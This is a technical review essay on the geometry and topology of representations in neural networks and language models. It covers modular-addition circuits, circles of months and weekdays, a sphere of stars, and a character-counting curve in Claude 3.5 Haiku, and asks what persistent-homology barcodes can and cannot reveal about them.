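With a single ring, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza account predicts. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in that network's logits, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. When Zhong and colleagues varied attention gradually from constant to fully learned, networks changed from pizza-like to clock-like, and some may have combined the two.

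A barcode of the embeddings can't distinguish these methods, because both start from the same rings and differ only later in the network.

### A disc or a torus

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) looked at the next stage and concluded that transformers with constant attention and those with learned attention use the same algorithm. They trained both kinds of transformer and two other networks, MLP-Add and MLP-Concat, all with n = 59. MLP-Add adds the two embeddings and passes the result to ordinary ReLU layers, while MLP-Concat places the embeddings side by side instead.

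The researchers recorded each neuron's preactivation, its value before ReLU, for all 3,481 pairs (a,b). They used a Fourier transform to find each neuron's main frequency, then analysed neurons with the same frequency together. For each group, every pair became a point with one coordinate per neuron.

Their theorem assumes that every neuron in the first ReLU layer has the form

cos(θa + φL) + cos(θb + φR),

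where φL and φR are constants, or phases, that training sets. Expanding the cosines gives

cos φL cos θa − sin φL sin θa + cos φR cos θb − sin φR sin θb.

If the two phases are equal in every neuron, each preactivation is a weighted sum of two quantities, cos θa + cos θb and sin θa + sin θb, which are the coordinates of the pizza disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons together preserve all four quantities, cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb. These describe one ring for a and another for b, whose product is a torus.

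The data matched these two cases closely. In MLP-Add and both transformers, the first two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance. In MLP-Concat, the first four explained about 25 per cent each. Zhong and colleagues had trained and published both transformers, one as an example of the clock and the other of the pizza, and the clock network also had a disc.

The variance figures also indicate how close the phases φL and φR are. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle and their differences are as often positive as negative, the share of variance outside the disc's two directions is the average of sin²((φL − φR)/2). If the phases are independent, this share is one half and the four components have equal variance. A share below 1 per cent requires a typical difference of less than about 12°.

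A small variation in the phase differences turns the disc into a very thin torus. The stability theorem implies that the two shapes have almost the same barcodes, so persistent homology can't show that the phases are exactly equal.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 100 networks of each type with one, two and three ReLU layers, and computed their Betti numbers. In the first layer, MLP-Add and both transformers mostly had the Betti numbers of a disc, (1,0,0), while MLP-Concat had those of a torus, (1,2,1). In later layers, many networks had circles instead of discs, and MLP-Concat changed directly from a torus to a circle. The logits should form a circle because they depend mainly on the sum.

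Some logits had the Betti numbers of a disc instead. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked some of these by hand and found a small hole that persistent homology had missed. The pizza formula makes such misses likely. With n = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor |cos((θa − θb)/2)| still falls to 0.027, so the hole's radius is less than 3 per cent of the ring's outer radius. Such a ring is very hard to distinguish from a disc.

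The Betti numbers are weak evidence for the disc because a single point has the same ones. The stronger evidence is that two components explain almost all the variance, the points are arranged as the formula predicts, and the neurons have nearly equal phases. The torus in MLP-Concat is more distinctive topologically, but concatenating the coordinates of two rings already gives a torus, so the shape can come from the input, as in the simulated grid cells.

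### How similar the architectures are

A neuron of the assumed form receives its largest input where θa = −φL and θb = −φR. If the phases are equal, this peak lies on the line a = b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues located the peaks in 703 trained networks of each architecture and compared their distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions and larger for distributions that differ more. They also recalculated both of Zhong and colleagues' numerical measures, using all combinations of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity instead of a random sample of 100.

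| Architectures compared | Peak location | Peak's distance from a = b | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| MLP-Add and learned attention | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| MLP-Concat and constant attention | 0.20 | 0.63 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| MLP-Concat and learned attention | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
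| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

The two transformers are the most similar pair in every column. Their peak locations are very close, although the difference is statistically significant, but they differ substantially in gradient symmetricity.

MLP-Add is also less similar to the transformers than the discs suggest. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used the centre of each neuron's activity instead of its peak, both transformers' distances from a = b were slightly closer to MLP-Concat's than to MLP-Add's. They conclude in an appendix that the transformers are far from plain vector addition.

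### Does a shared shape imply a shared algorithm?

The results are strong evidence against a clean division at this stage, with constant attention producing a disc and learned attention producing a circle, but they don't show that every network then performs the same computation.

The theorem excludes the clock by assumption. It assumes that neurons add a function of a alone to a function of b alone. No such sum can equal cos(θa + θb), so these neurons can't contain the clock's angle sum. The case against the clock therefore depends on how well real neurons fit the assumed form. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a good fit across many training settings in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). But in the transformers with learned attention, some first-layer neurons also had a component that depended on a + b, which suggests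 that attention does some multiplication.

The same disc can also feed different computations. Zhong and colleagues describe an alternative in which the network projects the average embedding onto the direction θc/2 and takes the absolute value. This gives the logit

|cos((θa − θb)/2)| × |cos((θa + θb − θc)/2)|.

It is also largest at the correct answer, but it has a different pattern across the wrong ones. Zhong and colleagues did not commonly find it in trained networks, but it shows that identical points at one layer don't determine what happens next. There are far more possibilities in a deeper network, or a language model with dozens of layers, than in a network with one ReLU layer, where only ReLU and a final set of weights remain.

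Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also argue that all four architectures use the same family of shapes because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. This is true, but it is a weak form of similarity, because any layer that takes weighted sums of the two embeddings produces a projection of that torus, whatever the network does afterwards.

Some of the disagreement is about what "algorithm" means. McCracken and colleagues describe a general strategy in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that all the groups share. They call it an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13. They explicitly allow both clock and pizza circuits as ways to carry out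 this strategy, so two networks can share an algorithm in this sense and still have different circuits.

A claim about circuits requires examining individual networks, not only comparing architectures. Zhong and colleagues classified individual networks, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with learned attention range widely between the extremes of MLP-Add and MLP-Concat. Neither of the two numerical measures always separates networks with constant attention from those with learned attention. This shows that architecture doesn't determine the method, but individual networks could still use different methods.

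The interventions by Nanda and colleagues don't distinguish between the two accounts either, because they show that the network uses cos(θa + θb) and sin(θa + θb) after the ReLU layer, where both accounts predict them. A more direct test would replace each first-layer preactivation in a clock-like network with its best fit of the form cos(θa + φL) + cos(θb + φR). If accuracy and the pattern of logits stayed the same, the network would not need multiplication in its attention layer. A change would mean that the disc is only part of the circuit.

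## Months, years and stars in language models

Unlike the small networks in the previous section, which were trained on a single task, language models learn from ordinary text. Their activations for weekdays and months still form rings. Researchers found almost all the shapes in this section with PCA and linear probes. Only *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) used persistent homology, and it found no loops.

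### Finding circles with a sparse autoencoder

Two numbers that vary within a plane may be two separate features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation of the axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their example of independent parts is latitude and longitude, and their example of parts that are never active together is dog breed, with one direction for each breed. A circle can't be split in either way. Whichever axes one chooses, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values.

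Real data never meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a straight line. A circle should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidate circles. A sparse autoencoder can use only a few directions at a time, so it tends to cover a circle with many directions, each active on a short arc and similar to its neighbours. The researchers grouped about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters by similarity. They then rebuilt the activations from each cluster's directions alone and plotted the principal components. They looked through about 500 clusters by eye and found weekdays,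 months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle.

When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by the two scores combined, these three came 9th, 28th and 15th. Another way of combining the scores put the months 105th, so the ranking helps narrow a search but doesn't settle which clusters are circles. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 clusters and found weekdays and months again, but no other clear case.

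The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component corresponded to how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape was closer to a cone. A cone has no loop if its points extend all the way to the tip, as they did for the head direction cells in non-REM sleep. A barcode of the same reconstructions could therefore have missed a circle that is obvious in the second and third components.

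### Interventions on calendar arithmetic

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 represents the months in a circle but does no better than guessing when asked to calculate with them, so the circle doesn't imply an ability to do the calculation.

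For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a circular probe to the activations at the day or month token. The probe is a linear map from the top five principal components to a plane, trained to place each day at its proper angle. To change Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. They measured the logit of the original answer minus that of the answer for the new day, so a negative value means the change worked.

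In the early layers, this intervention had almost the same effect as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token, especially for weekdays. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference was −2.58 with a fitted probe and −2.01 with the plane from the autoencoder cluster, even though the cluster came from general text rather than these prompts. The cluster's plane also transferred better to layer 6, where it gave −2.32, while the probe fitted at layer 8 gave 0.03.

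They also moved the activation to positions inside and outside the circle, at 100 angles and distances from 0 to 2 times the radius. The model's top answer depended mainly on the angle.

This is good evidence that later layers read the day from its position in the plane, but weaker evidence about how they add two days to it. The intervention replaces one day with another, and any method of addition would then give the answer for the new day, whether it rotates the circle or looks the day up in a table.

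### When a concept and its representation share a topology

A circle of months looks right because we already think of the year as a cycle. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, set out when this correspondence should hold. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the dates of the year with the number of days between them, going the shorter way round. Their continuous correspondence hypothesis has two parts:

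- Nearby values have nearby representations, with no jumps.
- Different values have different representations.

They also assume that the set of values is compact, which roughly means closed and bounded. By a standard theorem, the map from concept to representation then also has a continuous inverse, so the set of values and the set of its representations have the same topology. An interval of years gives a curve with two ends, and a cycle of dates gives a loop.

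The topology can change if any of these conditions fails. If the representation jumps, a single curve can break into pieces. If two values share a representation, the shape can fold. For instance, a model that recorded only average temperature would put April and October in about the same place and flatten the cycle of the year into an arc. Compactness is needed because the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, which form a line segment with one end missing, can wrap once around a circle continuously and without overlap, even though a segment and a circle have different topology.

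Modell and colleagues tested the hypothesis on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on the representations of years that Engels and colleagues had found in GPT-2. For the years, they measured each year's position along a graph of nearest neighbours, starting from 1900. The rank correlation between position and year was above 0.99 by Spearman's measure and 0.97 by Kendall's. This is strong evidence that the years lie in order along a curve.

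The evidence for the two loops is a plot of three principal components, in which the colours appear in the order of the colour wheel. The researchers removed pale and very bright colours, along with some outliers, which helped the loop appear. The full range of colours, with greys in the middle, forms a solid with no hole, so a larger sample could have filled the loop.

They add a second hypothesis about distance. Suppose that, for values a short distance d apart, the cosine similarity of their representations is a smooth function g(d²) that starts at 1 and falls. The representations have length 1, so the squared distance between them is

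2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d².

Each short step along the curve is then √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step in the concept, and adding up the steps gives the same ratio for any path. Lengths along the curve would therefore be proportional to lengths in the concept even when the curve bends through many dimensions, but straight-line distances would not. A Vietoris–Rips complex uses straight-line distances, so the bending affects the barcode.

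An ordered quantity without a cycle should produce no loop. *Time in the Residual Stream* compared activations for short and long time horizons and found barcodes that were hard to tell apart, with no marked loops in any model. This fits either an open curve or a shapeless cloud. The evidence for a roughly linear signal comes from the paper's probes. The paper also reports equal numbers of H0 bars in the two conditions, but every point starts one such bar, so clouds with the same number of points have equal counts unless short bars are dropped first.

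### Seven days or a continuous ring

The hypothesis predicts much less about weekdays if a weekday is one of seven separate values, because any seven distinct points have the same topology, however they are arranged. The circle, and any loop in the barcode, would then reflect the distances between the days rather than a continuous variable.

Engels and colleagues had some evidence for continuity. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but concluded that they mean little. Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

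To test whether the shifts had any effect, they also moved the activation halfway to a neighbouring day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance along the direction that separates late from early times, which is almost perpendicular to the ring, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

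Prompts that were ambiguous between two days didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. When a prompt gave Monday and Tuesday equal weight, its activation stayed near one day's direction and moved towards the centre of the ring.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, and they read this as seven separate states. Other researchers had found that their measure, sensitivity to small changes, is usually low where activations naturally occur. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity is not a fully reliable sign of this, and that the logits for the names of the days explain part of the pattern. When they steered at layer 28, close to the output, the output changed more smoothly, which may be why earlier work found a continuous response.

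A barcode could separate the two possibilities by the birth of the loop and by H0, but both would produce a long H1 bar. Seven tight clusters evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 have a loop from 0.87 to 1.95, and in H0 they remain seven pieces up to 0.87. A densely filled circle of the same radius has a loop from nearly 0 to 1.73.

The loop would be much harder to detect in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues took tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday and found that activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius, even within the plane of the ring. Neighbouring days were only 0.9 radii apart, so this scatter would probably hide the loop. Most of it came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. When the researchers put each of the seven days at the end of the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations,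 the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven clear clusters appeared. For barcodes of natural text, this kind of matched subtraction may matter more than the choice of distance.

### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues argue in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that the circle comes from the text. For any two words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding them near each other and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their individual probabilities. The association between them is

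Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

It is zero if the words occur together as often as they would by chance. Earlier work showed that simple word embeddings approximately encode the leading eigenvectors of this table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Number the months m = 0 to 11 and suppose that the association between two months depends only on the interval d between them. Call it c(d), where c(1) is the same for January and February as for December and January. Multiply the table by the list of values cos(2πkn/12), for some whole number k. The entry for month m is

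Σₙ c(m − n) cos(2πkn/12) = λₖ cos(2πkm/12),

where λₖ = Σ c(d) cos(2πkd/12), summed over d = 0 to 11. The sine parts cancel because c(d) = c(−d). The cosine is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue λₖ, and the same calculation works for the sine. Scaling both gives month m the coordinates

√(λₖ/6) × (cos(2πkm/12), sin(2πkm/12)).

For k = 1, these are twelve points on a circle, 30° apart and in calendar order. For k = 2, the months go around a second circle twice, so January and July coincide there. There are five such circles, plus a single coordinate whose sign alternates from month to month. The first circle is the most visible if λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue.

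Karkada and colleagues found that the association falls roughly exponentially with the interval. If the year has length 2 and σ is the distance over which the association falls by a factor of e, the radius of the nth circle is proportional to

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

This formula is exact in the limit of many evenly spaced words. The radii shrink fairly slowly as n grows. If the association falls by a factor of e every two months, σ is 1/3, and the second and third circles have 62 and 44 per cent of the first one's radius. For exactly twelve months, the figures are 65 and 48 per cent. This slow decrease explains why Modell and colleagues saw the circle of months also bend up and down in three dimensions.

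The extra circles have a large effect on the barcode. With all dimensions kept, the squared distance between two months is 2(c(0) − c(d)). The loop is born when neighbours join and dies when months four apart join, so the ratio of death to birth is

√[(c(0) − c(4)) / (c(0) − c(1))].

In the same example, this ratio is 1.47, compared with 3.35 for twelve points on a flat circle. If the association falls exponentially, the ratio can't exceed 1.71, however slow the fall. The theory therefore predicts a weak loop in the full space, even without noise. Keeping only the first two components would raise the ratio to 3.35 but discard about half the variance among the months.

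### Removing the evidence about months

If the circle came only from sentences that mention two months, deleting those sentences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They describe the test as removing all sentences that mention two months together. In the calculation, they set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance.

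The months still formed a circle in the right order in a 1,000-dimensional embedding. (The researchers left May out when they computed the principal components, because "may" is usually a verb.) The similarities between months also closely matched the original ones, even though the embedding had no direct information about them.

The circle survives the deletion because many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". The eigenvalues for the yearly cycle grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only the 144 entries for pairs of months. The embedding has far fewer dimensions than words, so it keeps the large shared pattern and loses the small change made by the deletion. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from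 "one" to "seventeen" were not.

This is a convincing test for word embeddings. For language models, the evidence is that the predicted shapes match the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers have not proved that a transformer must learn the same geometry, and context changes that geometry. In Gemma, "May" appears in its proper place among the months when the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

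The same theory covers sequences without a cycle, such as historical years, which form an open curve with ripples. The symmetry there is only approximate, and the curve has kinks at the years of the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them.

### Chords and other symmetries

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the argument from cycles to any finite group of symmetries, and to continuous symmetries such as rotations. A group here is a set of rearrangements of the words, such as moving every month forward by the same number of places. If no rearrangement in the group changes the associations, the coordinates of the embeddings are entries of the group's irreducible representations, which are its smallest building blocks when it is written as matrices. For a cycle, these entries are the sines and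 cosines above.

For the months, the average association at each interval explained 87 per cent of the variation in the actual table. The first four components matched the two predicted circles with a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the labels.

Their new test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Transposition moves all the notes of a chord up or down by the same amount, and inversion reflects them, which turns major chords into minor ones. Together, these operations form a group with 24 elements. Requiring the associations to be unchanged under both operations left 19 free numbers, which explained 82 per cent of the variation. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

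The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords. The leading pair of components matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and the chords followed the circle of fifths, in which neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart. Ordering the chords by single semitones would have produced the same barcode, because both orders place twelve evenly spaced points on each circle and differ only in how the points are labelled.

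### A sphere of stars

A language model's representations of objects in the night sky should form a sphere if the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for such a sphere in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations and 15 others, such as the Orion Nebula. They put each object into 25 prompts about what lies nearby, such as "the closest constellation to X is". None of the prompts mentioned coordinates.

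At each layer, they took the last token's activation, kept the top eight principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the object's true position on a unit sphere. They predicted each object's position using a map fitted to all the other objects. In six models, the best layers explained 65 to 85 per cent of the variance in position, and the median error was as low as 12° to 21°. This is fairly accurate, since random guesses would have a median error of 90° and a typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°.

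The result depended on the prompts, and the signal almost vanished from the top eight components with general ones, such as questions about an object's age or temperature. The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, did poorly throughout, but it placed over 70 per cent of the objects within 1° when asked directly for coordinates. It evidently has much better information about the sky than this sphere would supply. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what role the sphere plays in the other models.

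### Sphere or flat map

A high probe score doesn't by itself rule out a flat map of the sky, with longitude and latitude as its two axes. If objects are evenly spread, a linear fit from a perfect map of this kind would explain about 52 per cent of the variance in position on the sphere. No flat map could exceed 67 per cent, because its predictions would lie in a plane and the sphere varies equally in three directions. Some of the models' scores are above this limit, but a map that bends through further dimensions, as the curve of years does, could also exceed it.

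Berdnikov and Liokumovich therefore looked for the map's edge. Two stars on either side of the edge are close in the sky but at opposite ends of the map. They modelled the distances between objects as a combination of contributions from each axis of the sphere and of the map. One axis of the map is almost the same as one axis of the sphere, so they left that pair out. The sphere still explained the distances well, while the map's longitude had zero or negative weight. This is good evidence against a flat map in the top eight components. They also found no consistent relation between an object's distance from the centre of the sphere and its distance from Earth, which makes a three-dimensional map of space unlikely.

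Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and concluded that the shape is a set of spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines on a sphere, rather than a sphere itself. The three harmonics of degree 1 are the ordinary coordinates x, y and z. The five of degree 2 are combinations such as xy and x² − y². In Mistral Large 2, components 1 to 4 mostly contained degree 1, along with a direction that separates stars from constellations. Components 5 to 8 contained degree 2, and degree 3 followed. Five of the seven models had this order.

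Their correction concerns geometry. As long as x, y and z are present, different positions have different coordinates, so the extra harmonics bend the sphere into more dimensions without changing its topology. The degree 2 harmonics alone would change it, because each has the same value at opposite points of the sky, and gluing opposite points together makes a different surface.

The origin of the sphere in text is less certain than that of the months. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, association between stars had essentially no correlation with their positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues then searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which the correlation was significant. Embeddings from these books matched the true sphere with a cosine similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 by chance, but some match was likely because the books were selected for this correlation. The researchers'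 simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would match the sphere as well as the model does. A large model's training data could plausibly include that much, but this is untested.

### What a probe leaves open

The probe shows that sky position can be read from the activations. It fits only 27 numbers, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested it on objects left out of the fit, so overfitting is not a serious concern. But they chose target positions that lie on a sphere, so the best-fitting projection from eight dimensions to three will look round if the fit is good, however the points are arranged in the other five dimensions.

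By the theorem that Modell and colleagues use, the points would have to form a sphere if the eight components depended continuously on sky position alone and the probe recovered that position exactly. Neither condition holds exactly. Constellations lie further from the centre than stars, and the frequency of a name in text also has some effect. The probe's error of 12° to 21° is about as large as the typical gap between neighbours, since 188 evenly spread objects would be about 15° apart.

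An H2 test would check for the cavity without using the positions. The barcode should have one long H2 bar and no long H1 bar. For a well-sampled sphere of radius 1, the cavity lasts until a threshold of 1.63, the edge of the largest regular tetrahedron that fits inside. The calculation is feasible because 188 points have about 50 million possible tetrahedra, less than a third as many as 250 points have.

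A topological analysis would have to use the principal components before the probe is fitted, because the barcode of the probe's output would partly reflect the targets the probe was fitted to. A suitable null model would be random Gaussian clouds with the same covariance as the data.

A positive result would show that the middle of the cloud is empty, which a linear probe doesn't test, but the probe would still be needed to show that the sphere in the barcode corresponds to the sky. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a few weakly represented objects near the centre could fill the cavity, and the higher harmonics should shorten its bar, as the extra circles do for the months.

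### Adding months in base 10

A ring that comes from word statistics could still be useful to a model. The small networks that learned modular addition suggest that a model could add six months to August by turning halfway around the ring. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 82 per cent of such month questions right when the interval is at most a year. They found that the model instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

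To find where the month and the interval combine, they first copied small parts of the activation from one prompt to another and checked whether the answer changed as expected. This happens at the last token in layer 18. They could not reliably find a calendar ring for the answer in that layer. The ring appeared at the last token only in layers 22 to 25.

They then copied the relevant part of the activation between month questions and plain sums. Copying from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from a month question into a plain sum made it output the expected total in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large as correct. The totals 3 and 15 remained distinct, although both correspond to March and would be the same point on a ring of twelve months, so the model can't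 be doing this addition on the calendar ring.

Llama does use other rings. At layer 18, it represents the sum with angles that have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Most of this information is written by 28 neurons, 0.2 per cent of those in the layer. Disabling them reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

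These results are compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the month at its own token in earlier layers. Replacing August with May on the ring would change the answer in the same way whether the model added 5 instead of 8 or rotated the ring. The two groups used different versions of Llama and different prompts, so the models Engels and colleagues studied may have used another method, but the interventions can't show which one they used.

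Word statistics are enough to produce the calendar ring, so finding one in a language model is not evidence of a circuit for modular addition. Once labels confirm the order of the months, the ring does support the claim that the model represents them by their place in the year. The interventions also show that later layers read the month from that representation. We don't yet know whether the ring's shape matters to any calculation, because Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 to February. The ring reappears at the last token at about the stage where that conversion should happen, so changing the activation there would test whether the ring plays a part in the conversion.

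## The curve that counts characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Nobody has yet traced a full calculation that uses a language model's ring of months. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic came much closer for a less familiar curve, which Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count the characters in a line of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes how the model determines where to end the line, including which components write and read the curve.

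Much of the text that models learn from, such as source code, old emails and court rulings, has a fixed line width. To continue it correctly, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. This is difficult because the model receives tokens without any information about their length. In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum.", which needs 10 characters including the space before it, so the model should break the line. To do this, it has to count the characters so far, infer the width from earlier lines, subtract to find that 8 characters remain, and compare that with the 10 it needs.

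Gurnee and colleagues took prose without line breaks and wrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

### Ten features along one curve

The researchers first searched a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. Ten features varied smoothly with the number of characters since the last line break. Each was active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. At most counts two features were active, so their relative strengths indicated a position between them. This arrangement, called tiling, also occurs in animals' brains, where each place cell fires along its own stretch of a path.

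Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components explained 95 per cent of the variance among these averages. The averages formed a curve like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The ten features alone reproduced almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Individual activations scatter around the averages, and probes trained to predict the count from individual activations had a typical error of 5 characters.

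A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, explaining 98.5 per cent of the variance. A linear probe can fit this well even when the activations lie on a curve, as long as the curve rises steadily with the count along one direction. A straight line could keep 150 counts distinct only if the activations for high counts were far larger than those for low ones, which a curve through several dimensions avoids.

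### Comparing the count with the line width

Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, both build and use the curve. Five heads in the first layer do most of the counting. Each multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by about four characters per token, then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. A single head's output lies almost along a straight ray, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together. Together the five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

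At the token for each line break, the model represents the finished line's width on a similar curve. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that compare this width with the current character count. An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a query and each earlier token's activation by another to get a key. It draws most of its information from the tokens whose keys have the largest inner products with the query.

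A circle shows why curvature helps here. Put count i at angle ωi and width k at angle ωk, and let the head rotate the count by a further ωε. The inner product is then

cos(ω(k − i − ε)),

which is largest when the line is ε characters short of its full width, whatever that width is. If both numbers lay along a straight line, the inner product would be proportional to i × k, which grows with both numbers and has no peak where they are close. The real curve combines several such circles with different values of ω, which makes the peak narrower. Sines and cosines explained at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

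The measurements fit this account well. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each count and each width. The directions for equal counts and widths had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 before the head's matrices acted on them. Afterwards, the similarity peaked close to 1, where the width was slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

One boundary head can't precisely track the number of characters remaining, because its output is similar with 5 and with 17 left. Two other heads in the same layer rotate the curve by different amounts, and their outputs change most over different ranges. The sum of all three outputs traces an evenly spaced curve for the number of characters remaining, and two components explain 92 per cent of its variance.

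In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions. Adding the two representations gives a sheet of points, and a plane separates the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. On real text, this plane ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen other token 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors occur because Haiku can't always predict the next word.

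### Testing the circuit

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading dimensions of the count curve from one early layer, Haiku's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they changed the count by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions in three early layers was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Similar interventions on the two-dimensional curve for characters remaining also worked.

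Another experiment used the circuit to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the prose example drew those heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings, and most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79. The few with large effects were mostly code delimiters, and strings that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to reduce the probability more. This is good evidence for the circuit because nothing about the task itself suggests that "@@" should matter.

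The study therefore provides most of the evidence needed for a circuit claim, but it lacks a control that moves activations the same distance off the curve. Its substitutions only moved them between points on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles words made of several tokens. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the work on the same model because its weights are not public.

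### A barcode with nothing to report

Counts run from 1 to 150 without wrapping around, so the curve has the same Betti numbers as a straight line, (1,0,0). An ideal barcode would show no loop and reveal nothing about how the model breaks lines. The circuit depends on how sharply the curve bends, how far apart the counts lie and which way the curve points, but rotating the curve would leave every bar unchanged.

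The final decision also depends on geometry that homology can't detect. The sheet of sums has Betti numbers (1,0,0), and these would be the same if the two quantities increased along the same direction. But the activation would then encode their sum rather than their difference, and no plane could separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

A real barcode might also contain a loop that the variable doesn't have. For example, the points could lie every 5° along an arc of a circle of radius 1, with a gap between the arc's ends. A loop is born when the ends join and dies at √3, as a full circle's loop does.

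| Gap between the ends | Birth | Death | Death ÷ birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 1.73 | 9.9 |
| 30° | 0.52 | 1.73 | 3.35 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.22 |
| 120° or more | no loop | no loop | – |

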